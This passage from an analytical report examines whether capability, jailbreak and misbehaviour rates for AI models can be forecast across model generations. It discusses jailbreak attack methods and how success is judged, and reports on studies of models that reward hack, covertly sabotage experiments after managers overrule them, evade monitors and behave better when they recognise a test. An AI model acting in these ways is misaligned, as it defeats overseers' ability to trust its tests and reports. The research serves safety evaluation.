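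A measurable trend may still give the wrong prediction. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. In one task, hindsight neglect, the model must judge whether someone was right to take a gamble, given what they knew at the time. For example, someone accepts a 90% chance of losing $100 for a 10% chance of winning $10, and happens to win. Taking the bet was still a bad decision, but larger models were more likely to judge such decisions by the result.

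OpenAI found that GPT-4 reversed that trend, although a forecaster extending it would have expected GPT-4 to do even worse. Jason Wei and other researchers had recently reported similar results for PaLM, which got worse at several prize tasks as its size increased and then improved in the largest version. Researchers call this U-shaped scaling. A plausible explanation is that medium-sized models learn a shortcut, such as judging a bet by whether it paid off, and only larger ones learn when not to use it.

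The GPT-4 result doesn't prove that size alone caused the reversal, because OpenAI had also changed its training methods since the earlier models. PaLM is better evidence, since its versions differed mainly in scale.

TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, had a similar history. GPT-3 models repeated more falsehoods as they got larger. Later, smaller versions of DeepMind's Gopher scored no better than chance, but the 280-billion-parameter version scored more than 20 percentage points above chance. However, TruthfulQA was built from questions that GPT-3 got wrong, and the Gopher result came from a multiple-choice version, so some of the difference may come from the test.

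### A formula with breaks in it

An ordinary scaling law can't represent a curve that turns round or suddenly steepens. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that can. With one break, it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is usually an error rate and x is a measure of scale, such as compute or the amount of training data. The constant a is the floor, and b sets the height of the curve. On a graph with logarithmic scales, c₀ sets the slope before the break, and c₀ + c₁ sets it after. The break is at d, and smaller values of f make it sharper. Each further break multiplies the second term by another bracket of the same form, with its own three constants.

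The formula extrapolated well in many tests. It gave the best predictions of the formulas compared on 69% of image-recognition tasks and 75% of language tasks, compared with 14% and 10% for the next best. But the data used for fitting usually included the region around a break. With enough breaks, the formula can fit almost any smooth curve, so a good fit to past data is weak evidence about what comes next.

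A sharp break is hard to foresee because it has almost no effect on earlier data. With c₁ = 5 and f = 0.1, the last bracket lowers the error above the floor by 97% at twice the scale of the break, but by only 0.05% at half that scale, which is far less than the noise in most measurements. Many different values of d and c₁ would fit the earlier data equally well, including values that put the break much further away. A gradual break gives more warning. With f = 1 and the same c₁, the error above the floor is already 38% lower at a tenth of the scale of the break.

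Caballero and colleagues tested this limit by training small models to add four-digit numbers. The break came at about 415 training examples, but they could predict the rest of the curve accurately only if their data included training sets of at least 720 examples, even though they had averaged over more than 1,000 training runs for each size. In a simulation with no noise, they still needed data up to about 415 examples, almost exactly where the break was.

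Frontier developers have only a few models to fit, often trained by different methods. Even with one break, the formula has six constants to fit. Caballero and colleagues fitted it to seven sizes of GPT-3 and successfully predicted an eighth on some tasks, but they found that seven sizes were too few for many others.

### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI made one of the best-known advance forecasts of a specific ability. It used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in Python, and recorded its predictions before GPT-4 had finished training. They came from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI fitted

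−average(ln pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

where the pass rate is how often a model solves a given problem. Suppose the left side is 3.2 for a small model, which is a typical pass rate of 4%, and halves with every tenfold increase in compute. Pass rates would then go from 4% to 20%, 45% and 67%. This looks like a sudden improvement, but the formula behind it is smooth.

OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. Forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest problems.

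However, the forecast didn't cover abilities that small models lacked altogether. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and used only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. It was predicting how rare successes would become common. The method is still useful for abilities that only seem absent. A pass rate of 0.1% usually looks like zero if the model tries a problem once, but 10,000 attempts would give about ten successes, enough to start measuring a trend.

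### Fine-tuning weaker models

If a model never succeeds at a task, giving it more attempts won't help predict when stronger models will succeed, but training it further might. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on examples of a task makes the ability appear at a smaller scale, and that with more examples it appears in even weaker models. They used this pattern to predict when stronger models would gain the ability without fine-tuning.

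They described success on a task as

success = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's training loss, B is the score from guessing, and E is the loss at which the ability appears. Success stays at B until the loss falls below E, then rises in a straight line. Fine-tuning on D examples changes E according to

E(D) = k·(ln D)^α + C

The researchers took copies of a 3-billion-parameter model saved at different points in its training and fine-tuned them on different numbers of examples. After fitting both equations together, they reduced D, the number of fine-tuning examples, to the handful that normally appear in a prompt. This predicted the loss at which a model without fine-tuning would start to succeed. They then compared the prediction with results from models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

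On all four tests, the prediction was within 0.1 nats of the true value. Snell and colleagues also left out the stronger copies to measure how far in advance the method worked.

| Test | What it covers | Extra compute needed before the ability appeared |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
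| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

If a developer's training compute grew fourfold each year, this would give about a year's warning for MMLU and less than six months for CommonsenseQA. The GSM8K figure is slightly too high, because one prediction made from stronger models narrowly failed.

The tests were also retrospective. Snell and colleagues chose abilities they knew larger models had, so the results don't show how often the method would predict an ability that never appears. All the models came from one family and differed mainly in size and amount of training.

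They made one forecast beyond the models they had. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming test. They predicted that if Meta trained a larger model on the same data, the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they couldn't check this. In that forecast, a gap of 0.15 nats corresponded to a model more than four times as large, so a small error in nats can mean a large error in model size.

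Fine-tuning also requires example solutions. These are easy to get for school mathematics but harder for long tasks that combine many skills, and Snell and colleagues warn that the method may work less well on such tasks.

### How often the trend is predictable

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined how often a simple formula works. It took results from an earlier study that related training loss to success on 46 tasks, and counted a task as predictable if its scores closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) met this standard. The other 28 included tasks on which performance got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, was too noisy or showed no trend.

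The 39% depends on the choice of tasks and models. For example, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the original study but not in a second group of models, because the second group covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal it. Some of the other irregular tasks might also become predictable with more data.

Other changes had larger effects. Performance on CommonsenseQA followed a clean trend in one study but changed direction in the other, where the test had a different number of answer options. Lourie and colleagues also found that changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training sets looked better. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, one training set seemed to give faster progress when they measured loss on web text, and the other did when they measured it on code.

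Averages over many tasks are easier to predict, because sudden gains on some tasks can offset slow progress on others. This helps explain how an index such as ECI can rise steadily while individual abilities appear abruptly. An accurate ECI forecast may therefore give little warning of a particular new ability.

### Forecasting in 2026

Recent papers haven't settled whether abilities seem to appear suddenly mostly because of how they are scored. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), published in October, still describes this suddenness as contested. There is more agreement that the accuracy of forecasts depends on how much of the training process stays the same.

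When the mix of training data is fixed, a model's loss is a fairly good guide to its abilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss then have similar abilities, even if they differ in size or design. But the relationship between loss and performance varies greatly between tasks, and on some tasks performance doesn't improve steadily as the loss falls. Forecasters therefore have to estimate this relationship separately for each task, and models that still score no better than chance provide little evidence about it.

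Forecasts across different developers' models are harder. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows simple power laws in controlled experiments, but that differences in training methods, noisy measurements and emergent abilities often break this pattern in practice. A major reason is post-training, the further training developers do after a model has learned to predict text. It can bring out abilities that were hard to see before, so models with similar training compute may perform very differently.

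The older results from OpenAI's HumanEval forecast and from Snell and colleagues are limited because they compare models trained in much the same way. Developers now gain a lot from reinforcement learning after the initial training, as reasoning models show, and the loss from initial training can't measure those gains.

More flexible methods have not solved the problem. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) predicts with a neural network instead of a fixed formula, but acknowledges that individual abilities remain hard to forecast reliably even with carefully chosen measures. A forecaster can be reasonably confident when smaller models trained by the same method already succeed occasionally. When they never succeed, the fine-tuning results support forecasts over roughly a two- to fourfold increase in compute.

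Another approach is to look inside the network for changes that come before an ability appears. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes such precursors in its survey of interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. A precursor could reveal progress while the model's answers are still wrong, but researchers would have to identify it before the ability appeared and show that it also worked in models trained by other methods.

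## Do jailbreak rates carry over to the next model?

Newer models usually score higher on capability tests, but forecasters have no similarly dependable trend for jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model break its safety rules. The usual measure, the attack success rate, depends on the attacks, the number of attempts and the judge as well as the model, so it can change even if the model stays the same.

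### A downward trend and a reversal

Some evidence suggests that newer models are harder to jailbreak. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 known attack methods on eight OpenAI GPT models and four Meta Llama models. Success rates generally fell from older models to newer ones, most clearly within each family.

Developers can train new models to resist attacks that are already public, so jailbreak rates on a list of known attacks could fall even if newly invented attacks worked as well as ever. Huang and colleagues found that small models sometimes had lower jailbreak rates than large ones because they couldn't follow the complicated instructions in an attack and gave incoherent answers. A more capable successor to such a model could be jailbroken more often even with the same safety training.

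*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found a reversal when it tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests with two kinds of attack. In adaptive search, an AI attacker revises its attempts based on the model's answers, while in one-shot persuasion it gets one attempt per request and no feedback. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges, each from a different company, agreed that the answer was harmful.

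| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Share of attempts that got any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Adaptive search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

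Fable 5's rate was less than half that of Opus 4.8. The same proportional improvement again would have given Fable 5.1 a rate of about 1.3%, but the measured rate was more than six times as high. Even a forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of three. Sampling error is far too small to explain the increase, since 15,652 attempts on each model give 95% margins of less than half a percentage point.

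The earlier improvement was weak evidence of a trend anyway, because Anthropic released Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 only 12 days apart and they belong to different model families. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are more closely related, but Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have helped both kinds of attack about equally, whereas persuasion became 18 times as successful and adaptive search less than twice as successful. This is only partly convincing, because persuasion depends entirely on how well the attacker writes one attempt, while adaptive search can make up for weak writing with more tries. A better writer could plausibly help persuasion much more. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would resolve this, but nobody has done so.

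Some of the change probably did come from the model. On child-safety requests, the success rate of adaptive search fell from 10.2% for Fable 5 to 5.5% for Fable 5.1, a drop that a stronger attacker wouldn't explain. The overall rate also hides large differences between subjects. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 4.8 overall but much better on cybersecurity requests, where it failed 1.2% of the time and Opus 4.8 failed 9.2%.

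Fable 5 also did well partly because it often gave no answer. Among answered attempts, adaptive search succeeded about 10% of the time against Fable 5 and 12% against Fable 5.1. If a developer makes the next model less evasive, perhaps because users complain about needless refusals, its attack success rate could rise even if its answers are no more likely to be harmful. The difference in how often the models answered doesn't explain the persuasion results, which differ just as much when only answered attempts are counted.

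### What counts as a success

How success is judged can change the jailbreak rate far more than the choice of model. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight kinds of attack on three open-weight models. One kind succeeded in 96.0% of 150 cases under keyword matching, which counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. The rate was 2.7% under a stricter method, in which an AI model checks whether the answer is specific and convincing. Of the 50 final answers the researchers looked at, 31 merely repeated the request.

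If a safety team had used keyword matching for its old model and the stricter judge for its successor, the jailbreak rate would have seemed to drop by 97% even if the two models behaved identically. The team couldn't correct for this with a fixed conversion factor, because the judges don't differ in a consistent way. For another kind of attack, a third judge found no successes, while the judge that had given 2.7% gave 37.3%.

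Huang and colleagues compared judges on 330 answers that people had already labelled. The reported accuracy figures imply that 73 of the answers, or 22%, were successful jailbreaks. One existing judge would have reported a success rate of about 92%, and another a rate of zero. The second judge still labelled 78% of the answers correctly, because most of the attacks had failed. A judge's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether it will give the right success rate.

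The judging rule also affects how the models rank. When Franco required only one of the five judges to call an answer harmful, Opus 4.8 had a slightly higher rate than Fable 5.1 (10.4% against 9.9%). When all five had to agree, Fable 5.1's rate was about three times as high as Opus 4.8's (4.1% against 1.4%). Fable 5 had the lowest rate under every rule.

This problem is easier to fix than a change in a capability benchmark, because nobody has to run the old models again. A safety team that has kept its old model's answers can have the new judge score them.

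### One attempt or a thousand

A low rate per attempt can still mean a high chance of eventual success. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

At p = 0.1%, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts succeeds with probability 63%. After 5,000 attempts, the probability is over 99%.

Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without a jailbreak. The model gave no harmful answers when they sent each request once, but when they sent each one 100 times, the stricter judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. The figure was about 42% in an informal check by hand. If every request had the same chance of getting a harmful answer, a 50% rate after 100 attempts would mean about 0.7% per attempt. A test that sent each of the 50 requests once would then have a 71% chance of finding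 no harmful answers.

Some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts at each of 100 requests, and the average success rate is 0.1% per attempt. If every request has that rate, they should succeed at least once on about 63 requests. If one request has a rate of 10% and the others have a rate of zero, they will succeed on only that one.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found that a defence with a lower failure rate per attempt does not always protect better against repeated attempts. They tested two defences for Google's open model Gemma with 100 attempts at each of 100 requests. One defence stopped 99.8% of attempts and the other stopped 95.6%, but attackers got through at least once on 12 requests with the first and 10 with the second. If every request had been equally hard, they would have got through on about 18 and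 99 requests, so most of the second defence's failures must have come from a small number of requests.

A forecaster could try to allow for these differences by assuming that success rates vary between requests according to a known distribution. If they follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, then after many attempts

share of requests not yet broken ≈ c·N^(−α)

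where N is the number of attempts, c is a constant, and α is smaller when more requests have success rates close to zero. With α = 0.3, for example, making ten times as many attempts halves the share of requests that still hold. Earlier researchers used this kind of power law to extrapolate from 100 attempts to 1,000. But *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success rates don't follow a clean power law.

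Extrapolation is hard because a modest number of attempts provides little information about the most difficult requests. A request with a 0.1% success rate has about a 90% chance of no successes in 100 attempts, so it usually looks the same as a request that never succeeds. In 1,000 attempts, the request with the 0.1% rate will probably succeed at least once.

Success rates also depend on how many attempts attackers make and how they arrange them. In a comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, changing both moved one attack's success rate from 64% of requests to 16%, and another's from 32% to 66%.

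Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compared jailbreak rates in single messages and longer conversations for 15 models. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 had similar rates with single messages, at 2.2% and 2.7%, but their rates in longer conversations were 11.2% and 24.7%. Some models, including all three from Amazon, had lower rates in longer conversations, so there is no general rule for converting one rate into the other. For one version of Grok, having reasoning mode on was associated with a rate 45 percentage points lower in longer conversations. A developer that changed only this default setting could appear to have made a much safer model.

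### Attackers who adapt

Even if a team keeps its judge, attack budget and settings the same, attackers change their methods. They look at how a new model behaves, drop methods that fail and develop ones that work. The attacks on the next model therefore don't come from the same set as those used on the last one.

Fixed attacks, which don't change in response to the model's answers, can give a very misleading forecast. Franco tried them almost 47,000 times on each of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. They succeeded 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5, while adaptive search succeeded 8.5% and 5.0% of the time, respectively. A team that tested only the fixed attacks would have seen almost no failures in either model and might have expected the same from the next.

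Defences change too, sometimes after a model's release. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours (hours of work by specialised AI chips) to search GPT-5.6 automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. It also reproduces jailbreaks that people report, adds protections and tests again. A success rate from launch day may therefore be out of date a month later, even for the same model.

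The most stable pattern is that experts manage to jailbreak each model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) states that the institute's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. Forecasting that skilled attackers will find one in the next model is much safer than forecasting a particular success rate.

Forecasts of general capability don't help much either. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attacks and found an R² of 0.097, so capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. It concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mainly on how much effort developers put into them. That effort can change abruptly when a company changes its priorities.

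### The same rate can mean more harm

Jailbreaks can become more dangerous even when their success rate stays the same, if the answers they produce become more useful. Complicated jailbreaks often make a model worse at its task, an effect researchers call the jailbreak tax. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that this tax is smaller for more capable models.

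Researchers tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions that mostly covered biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could think for as long as possible, and 2% under the strongest attack. On every test, Opus 4.6 in this mode scored higher with a jailbreak than Sonnet 4.5 did without one.

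Suppose attackers succeed 2% of the time against both an old model and its successor. The old model normally answers 60% of difficult technical questions correctly, but only 40% when jailbroken. The new model's accuracy falls from 90% to 83%. A successful attacker therefore gets about twice as many correct answers from the new model, even though the attack success rate hasn't changed.

Multiple-choice questions are only a rough guide to the help an attacker could get with a long project. In an early experiment by Zhu and colleagues, jailbreaks cut performance on an agentic task by an average of 40%, even for a version of Opus 4.6. Jailbreaks may therefore still substantially reduce performance on more complex work, but the researchers recommend that developers not count on this when arguing that a model is safe.

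Success rates can also overstate the harm, because judges often count answers as successes even when they are too vague to be useful. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, attacks succeeded on 67 of 100 requests, but only 24 produced specific, practical help. If the next model gave such help on 48 requests, the success rate could still be 67%.

### Expert time

Another way to measure safeguards is to record how long experts take to defeat them. The UK AI Security Institute tested two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system and more than 7 hours in the later one, about 40 times as long.

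Expert time has advantages over an attack success rate. Experts can use whatever works, so the measure allows for attackers who adapt. It can also keep rising after familiar attacks have stopped working, and it comes closer to measuring how much effort an attacker needs, which is what a defender wants to know.

But two results are a poor basis for a trend. The institute's report covered models released up to October 2025, so GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, came at least about six months after the second system. If the time needed had kept growing 40-fold every six months, GPT-5.5 would have taken at least 280 hours, but the institute needed only six, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

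The forecast may have failed mostly because the tests covered different subjects. The test of GPT-5.5 was about cybersecurity, and biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies said that finding a jailbreak for a single model took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Six hours for cybersecurity could therefore be a large improvement over earlier models.

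The 40-fold increase also comes from comparing two different kinds of work. The experts found and applied an already public weakness to jailbreak the earlier system, but had to develop a new jailbreak for the later one. The earlier system would have taken longer to jailbreak if nobody had published the weakness, even with the same safeguards.

A single search is also a very noisy measurement. If experts were equally likely to find a jailbreak in every hour of work, one search that succeeded after 7 hours would give a 90% interval of about 2 to 136 hours for the true average. The result also depends on how much access testers have. The security company Penligent reports that the institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6 up to its launch. Some took only hours to find, but the testers had extensive grey-box access, meaning some inside information or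 privileges that ordinary users lack.

The series may also have gaps. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released that model without the institute's testing, the first time it had done so. Even when the institute tests a model, the result may not describe the product people use. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after the six-hour jailbreak, and The Decoder reports that the institute couldn't verify the final version.

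For now, expert time is a better measure of protection than an attack success rate, but it is no better for extrapolating to the next model. A forecaster can use the latest result for the same kind of misuse as a rough starting point, with a range of at least a factor of ten. To estimate a trend, the same team would have to test old and new models on the same subject with the same access, preferably with several independent searches for each model.

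The research organisation FAR.AI has come closer to this by estimating attackers' costs in dollars. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tested under identical conditions whether four models would help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. That last figure is only a lower limit, so if the next Fable model got the same result, the true cost of breaking it could still be much higher or lower than for Fable 5.

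## Do rates of misbehaviour carry over to the next model?

Models also misbehave when nobody is trying to jailbreak them. They may cheat on a task, deceive a user or sabotage work they object to. Such behaviour is often rare in tests, so a forecast for the next model may depend on a few cases.

### Four failures against none

Jaffe and Sherburn checked runs of TasteVal, the benchmark of experimental judgement, for reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score in ways the task doesn't permit. Each model attempted each of eight tasks six times. GPT-4 reward hacked in 4 of its 48 runs (8%), and GPT-6 Astra in none of its 48.

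If the two models were equally likely to hack and four of the 96 runs contained a hack, there would be a 12% chance that all four came from the same model. This is the p-value of Fisher's exact test, so the difference isn't significant. Given that GPT-6 Astra had no hacked runs, GPT-4 would have needed six for a p-value below 5%.

A model can show no failures in testing and still have a fairly high failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. The 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 48 clean runs, the limit is about 6%. Lowering it to 1% requires about 300 clean runs, and lowering it to 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000.

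GPT-5.2 also had no hacked runs, but GPT-5.4 hacked in 8% of its runs. The ten OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra averaged about 4%, and chance could easily produce the differences between them even if that were the true rate for all ten.

The comparison has other weaknesses. GPT-4 worked with a simplified set of actions. Attempts at the same task aren't fully independent, because one loophole could account for several hacks. An AI auditor looked for the hacks, and Jaffe and Sherburn confirmed by hand each one it flagged. This check removes false alarms but doesn't find hacks the auditor missed, which may be more common if newer models cheat more subtly.

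### More tests or more models

A hierarchical model shows how little extra tests of one model help a forecast for the next. It separates chance variation between trials of one model from variation in the underlying rates between models. Suppose the logarithm of each model's rate is a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation τ, and testers then see a random number of failures at that rate. If they have tested m models n times each and the typical rate is p, the variance of their forecast for the next model's log rate is roughly

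τ²(1 + 1/m) + 1/(m·n·p)

The term 1/(m·n·p) is one divided by the expected number of failures, so it shrinks with more trials. The term τ²(1 + 1/m) doesn't contain n. It covers how far the next model may lie from the average, and how uncertain the average is when only m models have been tested.

Suppose the typical rate is 2% and a typical model differs from that by a factor of two, so τ is ln 2.

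| Tests so far | 90% range for the next model's rate |
|---|---|
| 1 model, 1,000 tests | 0.38% to 10.5% |
| 1 model, 10,000 tests | 0.40% to 10.1% |
| 5 models, 200 tests each | 0.54% to 7.4% |
| 5 models, 2,000 tests each | 0.57% to 7.0% |

Nine thousand extra tests of one model barely change the range. Spreading the original 1,000 tests over five models narrows it considerably more.

These ranges assume that the forecaster already knows τ, which nobody can estimate from one model. If five models showed a spread of a factor of two, the uncertainty about τ would widen the last range in the table to about 0.4–10%. With only two models, the lower end would be about 0.01% and there would be no useful upper limit. The calculation also treats the models as exchangeable, so it doesn't allow for a trend or a break.

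### Which rates rose and which fell

A useful series of measurements needs several models and one unchanged test. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) come close in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. They audited 3,810 successful attempts at five benchmarks, including SWE-Bench Pro, where agents fix problems in real software projects. In some tasks, the project's version history still contained the official fix, so an agent could look it up. AI judges counted a success as reward hacking only if they found evidence that the agent had knowingly used a forbidden shortcut and that the shortcut was relevant to its score.

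In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested for sabotage by running a scenario 20 times with each model. In the scenario, an agent in a simulated AI company has objected to an experiment, managers have overruled it, and it has the access it would need to interfere.

| Test | Models, oldest first | Rates |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking on SWE-Bench Pro | Opus 4.7, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 | 24%, 73%, 11% |
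| Hacking on SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | 2%, 68%, 0% |
| Hacking on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | 1%, 13%, 0% |
| Hacking on TasteVal | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | 0%, 8%, 4%, 2%, 0% |
| Unauthorised interference in the sabotage scenario | Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 | 40%, 65%, 10%, 25% |
| Unauthorised interference in the sabotage scenario | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | 25%, 35% |

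The SWE-Bench Pro rates rose steeply and then fell sharply at both companies. Someone forecasting in the summer of 2026 would have predicted around 70% for the next models, or more if they had extended the trend. Sampling error is far too small to explain how wrong that forecast would have been.

A small part of the drop comes from how Luo and colleagues calculated the rates. They counted only tasks that a model passed, so if a model stops cheating on a task and then fails it, that task no longer counts towards its rate. Fable 5's rate was still 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed. GPT-6 Astra passed only 8 fewer tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, so it must have passed at least 63 of the 71 tasks on which Sol had cheated without a confirmed hack of its own.

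More seriously, the researchers used existing test runs without checking that every model had the same access to version histories and the internet. If someone had closed off the histories before testing the newest models, the rate would have fallen even if those models were just as inclined to misbehave. Running GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in the same environment would settle whether the models themselves differ.

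Rates on one test are also a poor guide to rates on another. Luo and colleagues cite METR's finding that OpenAI's o3 hacked in 30.4% of runs on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another, possibly because it could see the scoring code for the first set. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in 21 text games and found that a model's hacking in one setting didn't predict its behaviour in another.

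*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found no significant trend over time in hacking rates on a set of programming problems, although rates fell among Anthropic's reasoning models as they became more capable. The researchers couldn't rule out that hacking had only moved to harder tasks. A model doesn't need to cheat on a problem it can solve honestly, so hacking rates on a fixed test can fall simply because the test is easier for newer models. To find out whether behaviour has changed, testers need problems that are about equally hard for each new model, including some that are impossible.

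In the sabotage scenario, the drop in misbehaviour from 13 of 20 runs for Opus 4.6 to 2 of 20 for Opus 4.7 is too large to be chance, but the increases before and after it could easily be due to chance. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates, partly because they refined the scenario mainly on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Later models may do better only because nobody searched for the version of the scenario most likely to make them misbehave. Any test built from an older model's failures favours later models for the same reason.

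In most cases of interference, the agent told the team what it had done. Ten of the twelve models never sabotaged the experiment covertly in 20 runs each, which puts the upper limit on the rate for each model at about 14%. Pooling their 200 runs would lower the limit to 1.5% by the rule of three, but that assumes all models have the same rate, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged the experiment covertly in 11 of its 20 runs.

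OpenAI compared two successive models on a much larger scale, using a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the recent evidence therefore suggests that rates of misbehaviour have fallen from their mid-2026 peak, but the older series give little reason to expect them to keep falling.

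### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make a misbehaviour rate fall even if the model would behave no better in real use. Suppose a model recognises a share a of its tests. If it misbehaves at rate v when it recognises a test and at rate u when it doesn't, testers will measure

a·v + (1 − a)·u

Suppose an old model recognises 20% of tests, never misbehaves in those, and misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is 8%. If its successor recognises 80% of tests but is otherwise identical, the successor's measured rate is 2%. In real use, where both models might suspect a test 5% of the time, both would misbehave 9.5% of the time. Rerunning the old model, as testers do when a benchmark changes, wouldn't reveal that the drop is misleading, because the old model would still score 8%.

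Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how well GPT-5.2 recognises tests. They showed transcripts of the model's work to separate copies of it and asked whether each transcript came from a test. The model copies classified 99–100% of transcripts from standard tests as tests, and 5% of those from real use. The copies often relied on obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

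A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also examined GPT-5.2's written reasoning. The model mentioned being in an alignment test in 27% of runs designed to detect scheming and 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored in 62% of those runs and 0.12% of real conversations.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour rate on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly dropped to zero. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signal associated with being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%. This shows that the zero was misleading, but 8% isn't necessarily the rate in real use, since altering a model's internal signals may affect its behaviour in other ways.

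The news site Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, although it writes down less of its reasoning. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, therefore concluded that low misbehaviour rates in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. The critique *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* adds that Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors while carrying out a side task, so written reasoning may be a less reliable check on Astra.

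Evaluation awareness is hard to correct for because its effect varies. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn looked through 16 runs by each of two models. Fable 5.1 discussed a possible grader in about half of its runs and often followed a stricter reading of the rules to avoid disqualification. They found no sign of awareness in Astra's runs, although Apollo did find signs of it in Astra. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro said it might be in a test in 12 of 20 runs. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs, compared with 4 of the other 8.

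If a new model behaves better in tests than the last one but is also more aware of being tested, I would lower the forecast of misbehaviour only slightly. Tests that models can't distinguish from real use are better evidence, though even these would miss misbehaviour that a model holds back until it could succeed.

### Failures too rare to appear in testing

A developer may test a model on 1,000 requests and then release it to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to extrapolate from the smaller number of requests to the larger. For each test request, they estimate p, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. This chance can be above zero even if the behaviour never appears in testing. If the behaviour is a specific sentence, they can calculate p directly from the probability the model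 gives each token.

The forecast depends on the most dangerous requests. Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

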